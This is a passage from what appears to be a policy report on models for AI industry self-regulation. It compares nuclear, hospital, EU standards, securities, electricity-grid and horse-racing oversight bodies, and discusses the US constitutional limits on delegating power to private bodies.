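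The NRC relies on INPO most heavily for training. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.120, requires plants to train their staff properly. The memorandum describes accreditation through INPO as "a means but not a requirement" for meeting the rule, so a plant could in principle satisfy the NRC some other way. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to grant, suspend or withdraw accreditation. The NRC nominates some of the board's voting members from outside the NRC's staff. It also sends an employee to watch selected board meetings, though not the final deliberations, and observes at least one accreditation visit a year.

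Under the memorandum, the NRC also would not normally cite INPO's training documents as a way to satisfy NRC requirements, because it wanted to avoid even the appearance of "codifying" them. INPO could therefore revise its guidance without asking the government to amend a rule, and could keep its other documents private.

The NRC kept its power to license plants, examine operators, investigate accidents, punish violations and order shutdowns. It also kept its own inspectors, typically two at every plant. If INPO found a problem, the NRC would leave the correction to INPO unless the problem was a significant safety matter and the NRC had no other reasonable way to do its job. The NRC had to verify INPO's data with a plant before using it in a decision about that plant.

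The drawback of this arrangement is that the public may not read INPO's evaluation reports, although NRC staff may read them at the plant or at INPO's office in Atlanta. INPO's defenders say that plants would be less candid if the reports were public, which is plausible. Tom Walsh, co-chair of a campaign group called Retire Nine Mile One, complained to the NRC that an industry group had become the watchdog and removed the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed. His complaint has merit, since people living near a plant cannot find out whether INPO rated it 1 or 4.

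Rees judged INPO a surprising success, and *Changing Business as Usual* agrees that it appears to have helped. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer over INPO's first 30 years. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power to INPO. The size of INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, which leaves no comparison group, and because the federal government also tightened its own regulation after the accident that led to INPO's creation.

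*Changing Business as Usual* concludes that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it, and gives two examples of failures when the government relied on it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged their mortgage investments. Electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for coal ash, which it did until a dam in Tennessee gave way in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

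The NRC may now be moving in that direction. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, reported in March that NRC staff had proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40% and hours on emergency preparedness by 56%. The plan still needed the commissioners' approval. An NRC official defended it, saying that mature programmes at the plants produced few findings. An NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors still catch things the plants miss, some of them significant. Few findings may mean that the plants are safe, or that they behave well because they are inspected.

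INPO's membership is also less complete than it was. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as a full member. The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A regulator that reduces its inspections because the industry polices itself needs a way to restore them for companies that don't join the industry body.

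### Hospital accreditation under Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, gives private inspection a more formal role. Before Medicare will pay a hospital, the hospital must meet federal conditions in areas such as nursing, infection control and fire safety. It can prove this through a survey by a state agency working for the federal government, or through accreditation by an approved private body, in which case the law deems it to meet the conditions.

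Congress gave this privilege to the Joint Commission by name when it created Medicare in 1965, so federal officials had no power to approve the Commission or withdraw its status. A 2008 statute ended the special treatment from 2010. The Joint Commission now has to apply to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, as its competitors do. The main conditions are:

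- standards at least as strict as Medicare's own, which the applicant must compare with the federal conditions one by one;
- unannounced surveys of each hospital at least every three years;
- trained surveyors, enough staff and money, and rules on conflicts of interest;
- prompt notice to CMS when surveyors find an immediate danger to patients, and access to survey results.

CMS invites public comment on each application and can approve an accreditor for up to six years. CMS can still have a state agency investigate a serious complaint at an accredited hospital. If the agency finds that the hospital breaches one of the main conditions, the hospital loses its deemed status and returns to state supervision until it complies.

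To check the accreditors, state surveyors re-inspect a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's survey. CMS then calculates a disparity rate, which is the share of all re-inspected hospitals where the state found a serious breach that the accreditor had missed and that had probably existed when the accreditor visited.

An accreditor's measured failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. The US Government Accountability Office (2004), in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals*, examined 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. State surveyors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had missed the problem at 123. The Commission therefore missed serious deficiencies at about 25% of all the hospitals examined, which is the disparity rate, but at 78% of the hospitals that had them. CMS reported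 to Congress that the disparity rate for hospital accreditors was around 40% in the mid-2010s.

These figures are worrying, but they do not show that the accreditors were wrong every time. Conditions can change in 60 days, two competent surveyors can disagree, and many of the missed deficiencies concerned the building rather than medical treatment. In 2018 CMS began testing a different method, in which government surveyors watch the accreditor's team at work. This removes the time gap, but a team that knows it is being watched may be unusually careful.

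In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (*BMJ*, 2018), Lam, Figueroa and colleagues compared how patients fared at 3,337 accredited hospitals and at 1,063 that relied on state surveys. They used the records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over, admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six common types of surgery, and adjusted for differences in how ill the patients were.

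| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-surveyed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. The differences in medical readmissions and patient ratings did, but they were small and in opposite directions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had no better death or readmission rates than those accredited by another body.

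The study was observational. State-surveyed hospitals are more often small and rural, and adjustment may not fully account for such differences between the two groups. The study also compared two kinds of inspection, so it does not show what would happen without any. It is still decent evidence that replacing state inspectors with private ones did not make patients much worse off, despite the disparity rates. Perhaps the deficiencies that accreditors miss rarely cause deaths, or perhaps state surveys do little good either.

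Nobody could run a comparable study on the AI harms that worry regulators most, because there would be too few disasters to analyze. A regulator that deemed an AI company compliant would have to depend on repeat inspections like those of CMS, so it would need staff who could test a frontier model themselves.

### How a European standard gains legal effect

Under the EU's presumption of conformity, legislation states what a product must achieve, and a private standard explains one way to achieve it. The toy safety directive, for example, requires that small children should not choke on parts of a toy. The European standard EN 71-1 sets out tests for this. In one, testers pull on a teddy bear's eye with a force of up to 90 newtons, roughly the weight of nine kilograms, to see whether it comes off.

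Regulation 1025/2012 governs how such a standard acquires legal effect. The European Commission drafts a request that describes the standard it wants and sets a deadline. A committee of member states votes on the request, and the Commission sends it to one or more of the three private European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Each organisation that receives the request has a month to say whether it accepts.

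A technical committee then writes the draft. Its members come mostly from industry, usually through national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. The EU funds organisations representing consumers, workers and small firms to take part, but they have far fewer experts to send. After a public consultation, the national bodies vote. Since 2023, only delegates of national bodies may take the key decisions on standards the Commission has requested. This rule mainly affected ETSI, where companies can vote directly.

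The Commission, with help from outside consultants, assesses whether the finished standard fulfils the request and covers the legal requirements. If so, it publishes a reference to the standard (its title and number) in the *Official Journal of the European Union*, and the presumption applies from then on. If a member state or the European Parliament believes a standard does not meet the requirements, it can object formally, and the Commission can refuse to publish the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

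The standard remains voluntary. A toy maker can use another design if it can show that the toy is safe, but that costs more. A company can usually certify its own toy if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it must ask an independent testing body to examine the toy. Most companies therefore follow the standard, which gives its writers more influence over the market than the word "voluntary" suggests. The EU AI Act uses the same mechanism.

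### What European judges will not let standards do

*Meroni v High Authority* (1958) limits how much power the EU can give to private bodies. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and the Court of Justice annulled the High Authority's decision. The court held that a public authority may delegate clearly defined executive tasks if it can strictly review how they are performed, but may not delegate discretion wide enough to amount to making policy. It also may not free the delegate from conditions that would have bound the authority itself, such as the duty to give reasons.

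Lawyers disagree about whether *Meroni* applies to harmonised standards. The Commission can argue that it delegates nothing, because following a standard is voluntary and the Commission decides whether to publish the reference. Critics reply that following a standard is often voluntary in name only, and that the Commission lacks the expertise to check the engineers' judgment. The safest design lets a private committee settle technical details, such as how hard to pull on a toy bear's eye in a safety test, but leaves policy choices to public authorities, such as how large a risk of mass casualties from an AI model is acceptable.

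In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it, so the court can interpret the standard even though a private body wrote it. The case arose after pyrite in the crushed stone under a Dublin youth centre swelled and cracked the building. The builder sued the stone's supplier for breach of contract, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone.

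The court also held that the presumption exists to let products circulate across the EU, and that it did not oblige an Irish judge deciding the contract dispute to find that the stone was of merchantable quality. The judge could also consider tests other than those in the standard. A buyer of an AI system could probably make a similar argument against a developer that relied on a harmonised standard.

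Harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public has a strong claim to read them, but standards organisations earn much of their income by selling copies. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, three on toys and one on nickel, and the Commission refused on copyright grounds. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. The court did not decide whether copyright protects such standards. In a related US case in 2023, a federal appeals court held that copyright law allowed Public.Resource.Org to post, free of charge, standards that the government had made part of the law.

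An AI body that hopes to fund itself by selling its standards should therefore find another source of income before it seeks this kind of recognition. It may also want to keep some test questions secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass, but the ruling makes that harder if the questions are part of the standard. The body could more easily defend publishing a standard that describes the method and keeping the questions in a separate, confidential test set.

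### Who has to prove what

The same certificate can carry a lot of weight with a regulator and very little with a victim.

| Legal effect | When the regulator asks | When a victim sues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight as evidence | The company must satisfy the regulator in the ordinary way | The victim must prove carelessness; the company can offer its compliance with custom as evidence of care |
| Deemed compliance | The company shows its accreditation; the government must find any breach through its own inspection | The victim must prove carelessness; accreditation is at most evidence of care |
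| Presumption of conformity | The company shows that it met the standard; the authority must show that the product still breaks the law or is dangerous | The victim must prove the claim; the presumption need not decide it, as in *James Elliott* |

The company that wants a presumption must first prove that it met the standard. A toy maker keeps test reports for this purpose, and an authority that doubts them can buy the toy and repeat the test. An authority could not buy a frontier model and examine how the developer trained it. Unless the law also required the developer to hand over its records and give inspectors access to the model, the authority would often be unable to rebut the presumption.

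The burden of proof matters most when neither side has good evidence. Engineers know how to test whether a toy bear's eye comes off, so the toy maker or the authority can usually settle the question. No test yet reliably shows that a frontier model is safe, or that one without obvious faults is dangerous, so in a dispute over such a model, the side that has to prove its case will often lose.

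## Giving an industry body power to bind its members

Companies could stay out of every arrangement described so far. US federal law, however, requires firms that sell shares to the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an SRO that can fine them or expel them from the business.

Congress has also set up bodies of this kind for the electricity grid and for horse racing. In all three industries, a public agency approves the private body's rules and reviews its penalties, and those affected can challenge the agency's decisions in court. The three designs differ mainly in what the agency can do when it objects to a rule.

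### How supervision of brokers grew

In 1792, 24 New York stockbrokers agreed to trade only with one another and to charge a commission of at least a quarter of a percent (López-Bermúdez, *Between Contract and Command*). Their club became the New York Stock Exchange, which fined and excluded members who broke its rules. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but left most of the regulating to the exchanges. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", loaded and clean, in the hope of never using it.

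The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to dealers who traded directly with one another instead of on an exchange. The SEC registered their National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year. Membership was formally voluntary, but the Act let the association forbid its members to give nonmember dealers better prices than they gave the general public. Dealers depended on trade discounts, so few could afford to stay out. The provision is still in the U.S. Code, but it has mattered less since 1983, when Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public.

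Under the 1938 Act, a new NASD rule took effect after 30 days unless the SEC objected. Congress reversed that default in 1975, after a paperwork crisis in the late 1960s helped bring down many brokerage firms, and most new rules now need the SEC's approval first. The 1975 amendments also gave the SEC more power to rewrite rules and review penalties. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the SEC went from holding its power in reserve to being directly involved, but concedes that some of the change was justified.

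The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to police dealers who had kept their trading margins on the Nasdaq market artificially wide. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. Some NASD members sued over the terms of the merger, but 64% of the members who voted approved the bylaw changes it required.

### What an association must show to register

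Section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act lists what the SEC must find before it registers an association. The main conditions are:

- the association has enough members, spread widely enough, and is able to enforce the law and its own rules;
- any registered broker or dealer may join, unless a listed ground such as past misconduct or lack of competence justifies refusal;
- members have a fair say in choosing directors, and at least one director represents investors and the companies that issue securities;
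- the association shares out its fees fairly;
- its rules aim to prevent fraud and protect investors, and do not fix commissions, discriminate unfairly or regulate unrelated matters;
- it disciplines members who break the rules, through a fair procedure;
- its rules restrict competition no more than the Act's purposes require.

Congress has since used the list to dictate particular rules. In 2006, for example, it required associations to regulate securities sales on military bases. An SRO that depends on such a list must accept that the legislature can add to it.

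After publishing an application, the SEC has 90 days to grant it or begin formal proceedings. Those proceedings should end within 180 days of publication, although the SEC can extend them. The SEC must register any applicant that meets the conditions, even if it would prefer to do the regulating itself.

### How a FINRA rule gets approved

Suppose FINRA wants to require firms to record their telephone calls with elderly customers. It files the text of the proposed rule with the SEC and explains the rule's purpose. The SEC normally has seven business days to return a filing that is not in the proper form. It then publishes the proposal and invites comments. Section 19(b) of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, sets deadlines that run from publication. If the SEC published the proposal on 1 March, the deadlines would be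 as follows.

| Days after publication | Date | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31 March | The SEC may approve the rule from now on; it needs good cause to act sooner |
| 45 | 15 April | The SEC must approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings |
| 90 | 30 May | Last date for that step if the SEC has extended the deadline |
| 180 | 28 August | The SEC must decide any formal proceedings |
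| 240 | 27 October | Last date for that decision if the SEC has extended the deadline |

The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the Act and reject any other. If the SEC misses a deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. This stops a slow or understaffed agency from blocking rules by doing nothing, but it also means a rule can bind a whole industry without any official having judged it.

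Some changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them. These include interpretations of existing rules, fee changes and matters of internal administration. The SEC has 60 days from filing to suspend the change and open proceedings. Exempting fees from prior approval is odd, because a body that firms cannot leave can easily overcharge them.

A 240-day wait for approval could be longer than an AI model stays at the frontier. An AI body could put general duties, such as testing for dangerous biological knowledge, in rules that need prior approval, and update the test itself through interpretations that take effect on filing. Developers would probably argue that a demanding new test is really a new rule and needs approval, so the statute should say which changes count as interpretations.

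### How a penalty becomes final

FINRA's enforcement department brings the case, and a separate office of hearing officers runs the hearing. FINRA must state specific charges, let the accused firm defend itself and give written reasons for any penalty. It can censure, fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar individuals from working for any member. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, then its largest fine. Most cases end in a settlement.

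A firm that loses at the hearing has 25 days to appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, a committee of people from inside and outside the industry. The council can raise or lower the penalty. FINRA's board can also review the case. FINRA then reports its final decision to the SEC, and the firm normally has 30 days to ask the SEC for review.

The SEC decides for itself whether the firm did what FINRA found, whether that broke the rules, and whether FINRA applied rules that are consistent with the Act. If the answer to any of these is no, the SEC must set the penalty aside. It can also reduce or cancel a penalty that is excessive or that restricts competition unnecessarily, but it cannot increase one. The firm then has 60 days to go to a federal court of appeals, which accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

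An appeal to the SEC does not automatically suspend the penalty under the Act. FINRA's own rules suspend fines and other lesser penalties while the SEC considers an appeal, but not expulsions or bars, so the gravest penalties take effect soonest. (A federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case.)

FINRA can suspend a firm without a prior hearing if the firm is in such financial or operating trouble that letting it carry on would endanger customers or others. FINRA must notify the SEC and promptly offer the firm a hearing, and the SEC can lift the suspension in the meantime. An AI body could use a similar procedure to stop a release that looked dangerous, since a full hearing might not finish until months after the model was in use.

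### The SEC's power over FINRA

The SEC can add to, delete or replace FINRA's rules by making a rule of its own. It must publish the proposed text with its reasons and let interested people comment in writing and in person. The amendment then counts as FINRA's rule, so FINRA must enforce it against its members even if it objected. Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the SEC rarely uses this power. The power still matters, because an SRO that knows its supervisor can rewrite a rule has good reason to negotiate.

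If FINRA breaks the law or its own rules, or fails without good reason to enforce them, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to 12 months or revoke it. The SEC can also remove a director or officer who wilfully broke the rules, abused their authority or failed without good reason to enforce compliance, but only after a hearing. Removing a few people is a more believable threat than revoking the registration, which would leave thousands of firms without their main regulator. The SEC can also prosecute a firm directly if FINRA does nothing.

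### The electricity grid

The power industry founded the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a large blackout in 1965. It began as a voluntary body, much like the association that the five developers might set up, and its standards had no legal force. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated NERC's standards. Congress responded in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

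Section 215 of the Federal Power Act allows the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and the power stations that keep it stable. The organisation must have the technical ability to do this, and must be independent of the companies it regulates while giving them fair representation. It must also share its costs fairly among electricity users, follow fair procedures, consult the public on standards and seek recognition in Canada and Mexico. FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006.

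NERC sends each proposed standard to FERC, which can approve it if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC has to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise but must not defer to it on how a standard affects competition. This division is sensible because engineers at the largest companies may know the most about transformers and also have the most to gain from keeping small rivals out. A standard takes effect only if FERC approves it, and Section 215 sets no deadline for FERC's decision.

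If FERC disapproves of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC. It can also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, such as protecting control systems from hackers, but it cannot write the standard itself. Thomas says that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. That seems too strong, since section 215 lets FERC take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to make it obey an order. Still, FERC could punish NERC for months and have no standard. An AI supervisor would need some way to fill such a gap, because harm might occur before the negotiations finish.

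NERC can penalise a company after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. It files the penalty and the record of the case with FERC, and the penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after filing. The company has 30 days from filing to ask for review, and FERC can also start a review itself. If neither happens, the penalty stands automatically. A review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders it to. FERC can affirm, change or cancel the penalty, or return the case to NERC, and the company can then go to a federal court of appeals. FERC can also penalise a company directly.

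Section 215 sets no maximum penalty but requires penalties to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation. A general cap elsewhere in the Federal Power Act, which Congress set at $1 million per violation per day, had risen with inflation to $1,584,648 by 2025. Actual penalties are usually far lower than the cap allows. In 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty, its largest at the time, for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. Fines on this scale would matter little to the biggest AI companies. NERC can also restrict a company's activities or operations, and a frontier developer would worry more about an equivalent power to halt a training run or a release.

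### Horse racing

Until recently, American horse racing had different drug and safety rules in each state. A series of horse deaths at the Santa Anita track in California in 2019 and federal doping charges against prominent trainers in 2020 increased the pressure for national rules. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private non-profit body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of them, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress named the Authority in the Act, as it had once named the Joint Commission for hospitals, so the FTC did not have to judge competing applicants.

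The Act covers thoroughbred racing, and states or breeding organisations can add other breeds. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who owns, trains or treats a covered horse must register with the Authority and agree to obey its rules. These rules override state law on the same subjects. The Authority can issue subpoenas, write rules that give its investigators access to stables and records, and ask a federal court to stop a violation.

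The FTC publishes each proposed rule for comment and must approve or reject it within 60 days of publication. It must approve any rule that is consistent with the Act and with the rules it has already approved. If it rejects a rule, it has 30 days to recommend changes, and the Authority may resubmit the rule with those changes. The FTC also approves the Authority's budget each year.

Under the original Act, the FTC could check a rule for consistency with the statute but could not replace a lawful rule it considered unwise. It could issue only temporary rules for racing, and only when necessary to protect horses' health and safety or the integrity of races and betting. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this left a private body with final control over policy. That December, Congress amended the Act to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, in words close to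 those in the securities statute. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* notes that the rules still bind everyone until the FTC changes them. Courts still disagree about whether the amended Act is constitutional.

Suppose a trainer's horse tests positive for a banned drug. The Authority can fine the trainer, take back prize money or, in the worst cases, impose a lifetime ban. Once the Authority notifies the FTC, the trainer has 30 days to ask an administrative law judge for a review. The judge decides afresh whether the trainer broke the rules and considers whether the penalty was arbitrary, and must rule within 60 days of the end of the hearing. Either side then has 30 days to ask the FTC to take the case, which it may decline to do. Under the U.S. Code, the penalty stays in force during these reviews unless the judge or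 the FTC pauses it, so a trainer could miss most of a season before winning an appeal.

### The three designs compared

| | FINRA | NERC | Horseracing Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Firms that trade securities with the public, and the people who work for them | Every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage grid, except in Alaska and Hawaii | Racetracks, and people who own, train, treat or ride thoroughbreds in covered races |
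| Who approves rules | SEC, within 45 to 240 days; silence counts as approval | FERC, with no deadline in section 215 | FTC, within 60 days |
| Who can rewrite them | SEC | NERC alone; FERC can reject a standard or demand a new one | FTC, since December 2022 |
| When a penalty takes effect | After FINRA's final decision; its rules delay fines and suspensions during an SEC appeal | No earlier than the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC | After the Authority's final decision, unless the judge or the FTC suspends it |
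| Who hears appeals | FINRA's own council, the SEC, then a federal court of appeals | FERC, then a federal court of appeals | An administrative law judge, the FTC if it takes the case, then a federal court |

The best features for a new body come from different existing arrangements. NERC's 31-day wait gives a public agency time to review a penalty before it takes effect. The SEC's power to rewrite a body's rules prevents deadlock over a missing rule. The FTC's 60-day limit best suits a fast-moving industry, if the agency has enough technical staff to use the time well.

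### When a company cannot leave

A trade association whose members can resign has to keep them reasonably content. Each of the three statutes removes that restraint. A broker that resigns from FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, and no rival association offers general membership. FINRA can also bring charges for two years after a firm leaves, so a firm cannot escape discipline by resigning, as the five developers could under their contract. On the electricity grid, a company must obey NERC's standards whether or not it has joined NERC, because its duties come from owning or using the equipment. Trainers agree to the racing rules when they register, but they cannot work in the sport without registering.

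López-Bermúdez argues that firms consent to FINRA's rules when they apply for membership, and that this contract justifies most of FINRA's internal discipline. The argument is weak when the only alternative is to leave the profession, as it was for the speed skater Claudia Pechstein. López-Bermúdez argues more convincingly that expulsion needs a fresh review by the SEC or a court, because it ends a business and the firm cannot take its customers elsewhere.

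Established companies could also use a compulsory body to keep newcomers out. Under the securities statute, if FINRA refuses a firm membership, the SEC can review the refusal and order FINRA to admit the firm. An AI start-up would need the same protection if the five developers' association gained control over who could release a model. It would also need a short deadline for deciding the appeal, because it might run out of money during a long one.

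The Cato Institute warns that safeguards bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. It would leave testing and auditing to private bodies, but a penalty or a ban on release would take effect only if a federal agency imposed it or had promptly reviewed it. That division is reasonable for ordinary cases but would be dangerous without an emergency power like FINRA's, because a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already public cannot be recalled, even if the agency later upholds the ban.

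Most of these safeguards protect the companies the body regulates. An investor who thinks FINRA let a firm off too lightly cannot appeal to the SEC, and if the firm appeals, the SEC can reduce the penalty but not increase it. The investor has to hope the SEC will bring its own case. A member of the public who believed an AI body had wrongly cleared a model would be in the same position, unless the statute let outsiders ask the supervising agency to reopen the decision.

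## Keeping enough public control to satisfy the US Constitution

When Congress makes an industry body's decisions binding, anyone the body rules against can challenge the arrangement itself. Brokers and racehorse owners have done so repeatedly in recent years, with some success. They rely mainly on the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that a private body may exercise government power only if a public authority keeps control of it. The EU's *Meroni* rule serves a similar purpose.

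The doctrine limits only government power, and the five developers exercise none when they test one another's models under a contract. The doctrine would apply to them if a federal statute required a sixth company to obey their association.

### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

The Supreme Court worked out the test in two coal cases. A 1935 statute let the producers of most of the country's coal and representatives of most of its miners agree on maximum working hours, which then applied even to producers who had opposed them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck this down. No official had any say in the agreement, and the producers who set the hours competed with others who had to follow them.

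Congress tried again in 1937. Under the new law, boards of coal producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission and the commission set the prices.

Courts still use nearly the same words. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan's 2026 opinion in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* requires a private body to function "subordinately" to an agency with "authority and surveillance" over it. The agency must be free to approve, reject or change what the body does.

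The Court's latest application of the test, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for people who might otherwise go without. Telecoms companies pay into it every quarter. A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, forecasts the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecasts to set the companies' contributions. The challengers said that the FCC had given away its power to a private company. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025) reports that the Court disagreed by six votes to three. According to Duncan, the Court considered the administrator subordinate for these reasons:

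- the FCC appoints its board and approves its budget;
- it makes no policy and is "just doing arithmetic";
- it must carry out all its tasks in line with the FCC's directions;
- the FCC can review its work afresh;
- its forecasts have no legal or practical effect until the FCC decides that they should.

The last item is less demanding than it sounds, because the FCC's rules treat a forecast as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. Silence can therefore count as approval, at least when the agency has had a real chance to step in and the private body has made no policy. An AI body that ran a test designed by an agency would fit this model well, but one that decided how much risk of a catastrophe was acceptable would fit less well, because it would be making policy.

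The Court did not say which of these features a scheme must have. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, wrote separately that she doubted whether the Constitution contains a distinct private nondelegation doctrine. Lower courts must still apply the doctrine for now.

### Expelling a broker before the SEC has looked

FINRA's defenders have long cited the SEC's power to review FINRA's penalties. In 2022 FINRA sanctioned Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, and ordered it to stop certain practices. FINRA later accused Alpine of disobeying the order and opened an expedited case to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect immediately, before any SEC review.

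Alpine asked a federal court in Washington to stop the case. The judge refused because the SEC could review all of FINRA's decisions, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities*.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed part of that ruling by two votes to one. It held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that "the lack of governmental review prior to expulsion" was unconstitutional (quoted in the National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News*, 2024). Later review was too weak a control for that one penalty, because even if the SEC cleared an expelled broker months later, the broker's customers would already have gone elsewhere. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out.

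The ruling was preliminary, so the court decided only what Alpine was likely to prove. It let the expedited hearing go ahead. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) notes that the court did not reach Alpine's principal constitutional challenges. The court did not decide whether FINRA may impose fines before the SEC reviews them, or whether the Constitution governs how FINRA appoints its hearing officers.

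Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the hearing as well. In his view, FINRA was already using executive power when it investigated, prosecuted and judged a firm that the law required to join it. The majority wanted a public official to act before the worst penalty took effect, but Walker wanted public control much earlier.

FINRA said it could adapt its procedures to the ruling, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025. López-Bermúdez goes further than the majority, arguing that the SEC or a court should also decide the case afresh whenever FINRA enforces federal law against people who are not its members.

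Two trial judges dismissed challenges to FINRA in spring 2026 without settling whether its structure is constitutional. In Washington, Judge Beryl Howell ruled in April on a suit by Alpine and another firm, Scottsdale Capital Advisors. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that she found most of their claims improperly pleaded. She held that the firms would have to bring the remaining claim, for a jury trial, directly in an appeals court.

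In North Carolina, Judge Matthew Orso ruled in March that he had no jurisdiction over a suit by a broker, Frank Black, because a federal appeals court could give Black an equally meaningful review. Black's lawyers say in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* that the judge agreed with them on every substantive point and acknowledged that FINRA "subverts the constitutional design". Without jurisdiction, Orso could not decide whether FINRA is constitutional, so such remarks do not bind anyone, but other challengers will quote them.

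Black's lawyers also say that FINRA fined him and his firm nearly $250,000 and banned him for life over a minor record-keeping violation, and that the SEC took 11 years to reduce the penalty to $73,500 and lift the ban. The seriousness of the violation is open to argument, but a delay that long is very hard to defend and would make even a generous right of review nearly useless to an AI start-up.

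### Horse racing: who controls the rules

Challengers in the horse racing cases object separately to the Horseracing Authority's power to write rules and its power to enforce them. Appeals courts now agree about the power to write rules but disagree about the power to enforce them.

In 2022, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, issued the ruling that led Congress to let the FTC rewrite the Authority's rules. Before that change, when people in racing objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to second-guess the rule. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that all three appeals courts to consider the change have found it sufficient.

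One objection was that a rule still binds people until the FTC changes it. Duncan answered that the FTC could delay the rule's start date while it considered changes. He also thought the FTC's final say over the rules mattered far more than its inability to appoint the Authority's board.

Challengers can still raise the concern in *Carter Coal* about competitors regulating one another as a separate objection under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The Authority overcame this objection because the statute bars people with a financial interest in covered horses from its board, and the challengers could not prove that any director had actually dealt unfairly. An AI body whose directors worked for the five developers would find the objection much harder to overcome if it ruled on a sixth company's product.

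### Horse racing: who controls enforcement

In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside three appeals court decisions on the amended statute and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. The two courts that have ruled again so far reached the same conclusions as before.

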